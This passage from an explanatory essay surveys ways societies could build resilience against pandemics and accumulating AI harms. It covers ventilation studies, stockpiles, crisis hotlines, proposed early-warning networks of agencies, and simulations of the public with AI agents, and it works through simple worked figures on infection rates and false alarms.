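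Cleaner indoor air protects people whether or not they cooperate with health measures. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region during the Covid-19 pandemic and estimated that mechanical ventilation reduced the risk of infection by at least 74%. Only about 3% of the classrooms had it, and those schools may have differed in other ways. Installing ventilation everywhere would be expensive, but it would also reduce ordinary illnesses.

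Even a much smaller effect could make up for lost cooperation. In the earlier example, each infected person infected 1.2 others if 75% of people took precautions, and 0.84 if 90% did. If cleaner air prevented 30% of infections in the less cooperative population, the result would be

*1.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.84*

The epidemic would then shrink just as fast as in the more cooperative one.

Stockpiles of masks, medicines and vaccines save time, but governments have to maintain them. The United States released about 85 million respirator masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had replaced few of them when Covid-19 arrived. Stockpiles therefore depend less on public trust than on legislators who will pay for supplies that may sit unused for decades. OpenAI's policy paper also calls for tools that could quickly identify and produce treatments during an outbreak. These tools would need safeguards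 because some of the same knowledge could help someone design a pathogen.

Crisis hotlines can work between governments that dislike each other. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries set up a direct line the next year, and the United States used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to explain the movements of its aircraft. A hotline costs very little, but it only helps if both governments answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

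### Watching for accumulating harm

All these measures work better if governments notice trouble early. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of agencies that would each watch one area, such as finance, the media or power grids, and share data on how AI harms combine. She models it on how financial regulators look for risks that could spread from one bank to many. For example, an agency that saw a rise in fake health advice could warn hospitals already coping with cyberattacks. A separate central body would oversee the most advanced AI, much as international inspectors monitor nuclear programmes.

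She argues that the complexity of such harms, which critics say makes them too hard to track, is the reason to look for early warnings. However, researchers do not know what thresholds to watch for, and warning systems for rare dangers produce many false alarms. Suppose society comes close to collapse in one year out of 50, and a warning system detects that year 80% of the time but also gives a false alarm in 10% of normal years. Over 50 years it would produce an average of 0.8 correct warnings and 4.9 false ones, so only about one in seven would be right. If governments announced emergency measures each time, people might stop listening.

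Simulations could help set the thresholds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest simulating the public with AI agents to find out, for instance, how many machine-written comments a government agency can receive before it can no longer tell what real people want. The agents may behave differently from people, so researchers would have to check the results against real cases.

A correct warning also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. A network for AI would have the same problem if the agencies could only share data. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI may give societies years to make an adjustment that once took decades, and may weaken the institutions that would have to make it. They are responding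 to some people's view that societies will adapt without such measures, as they did to the printing press.
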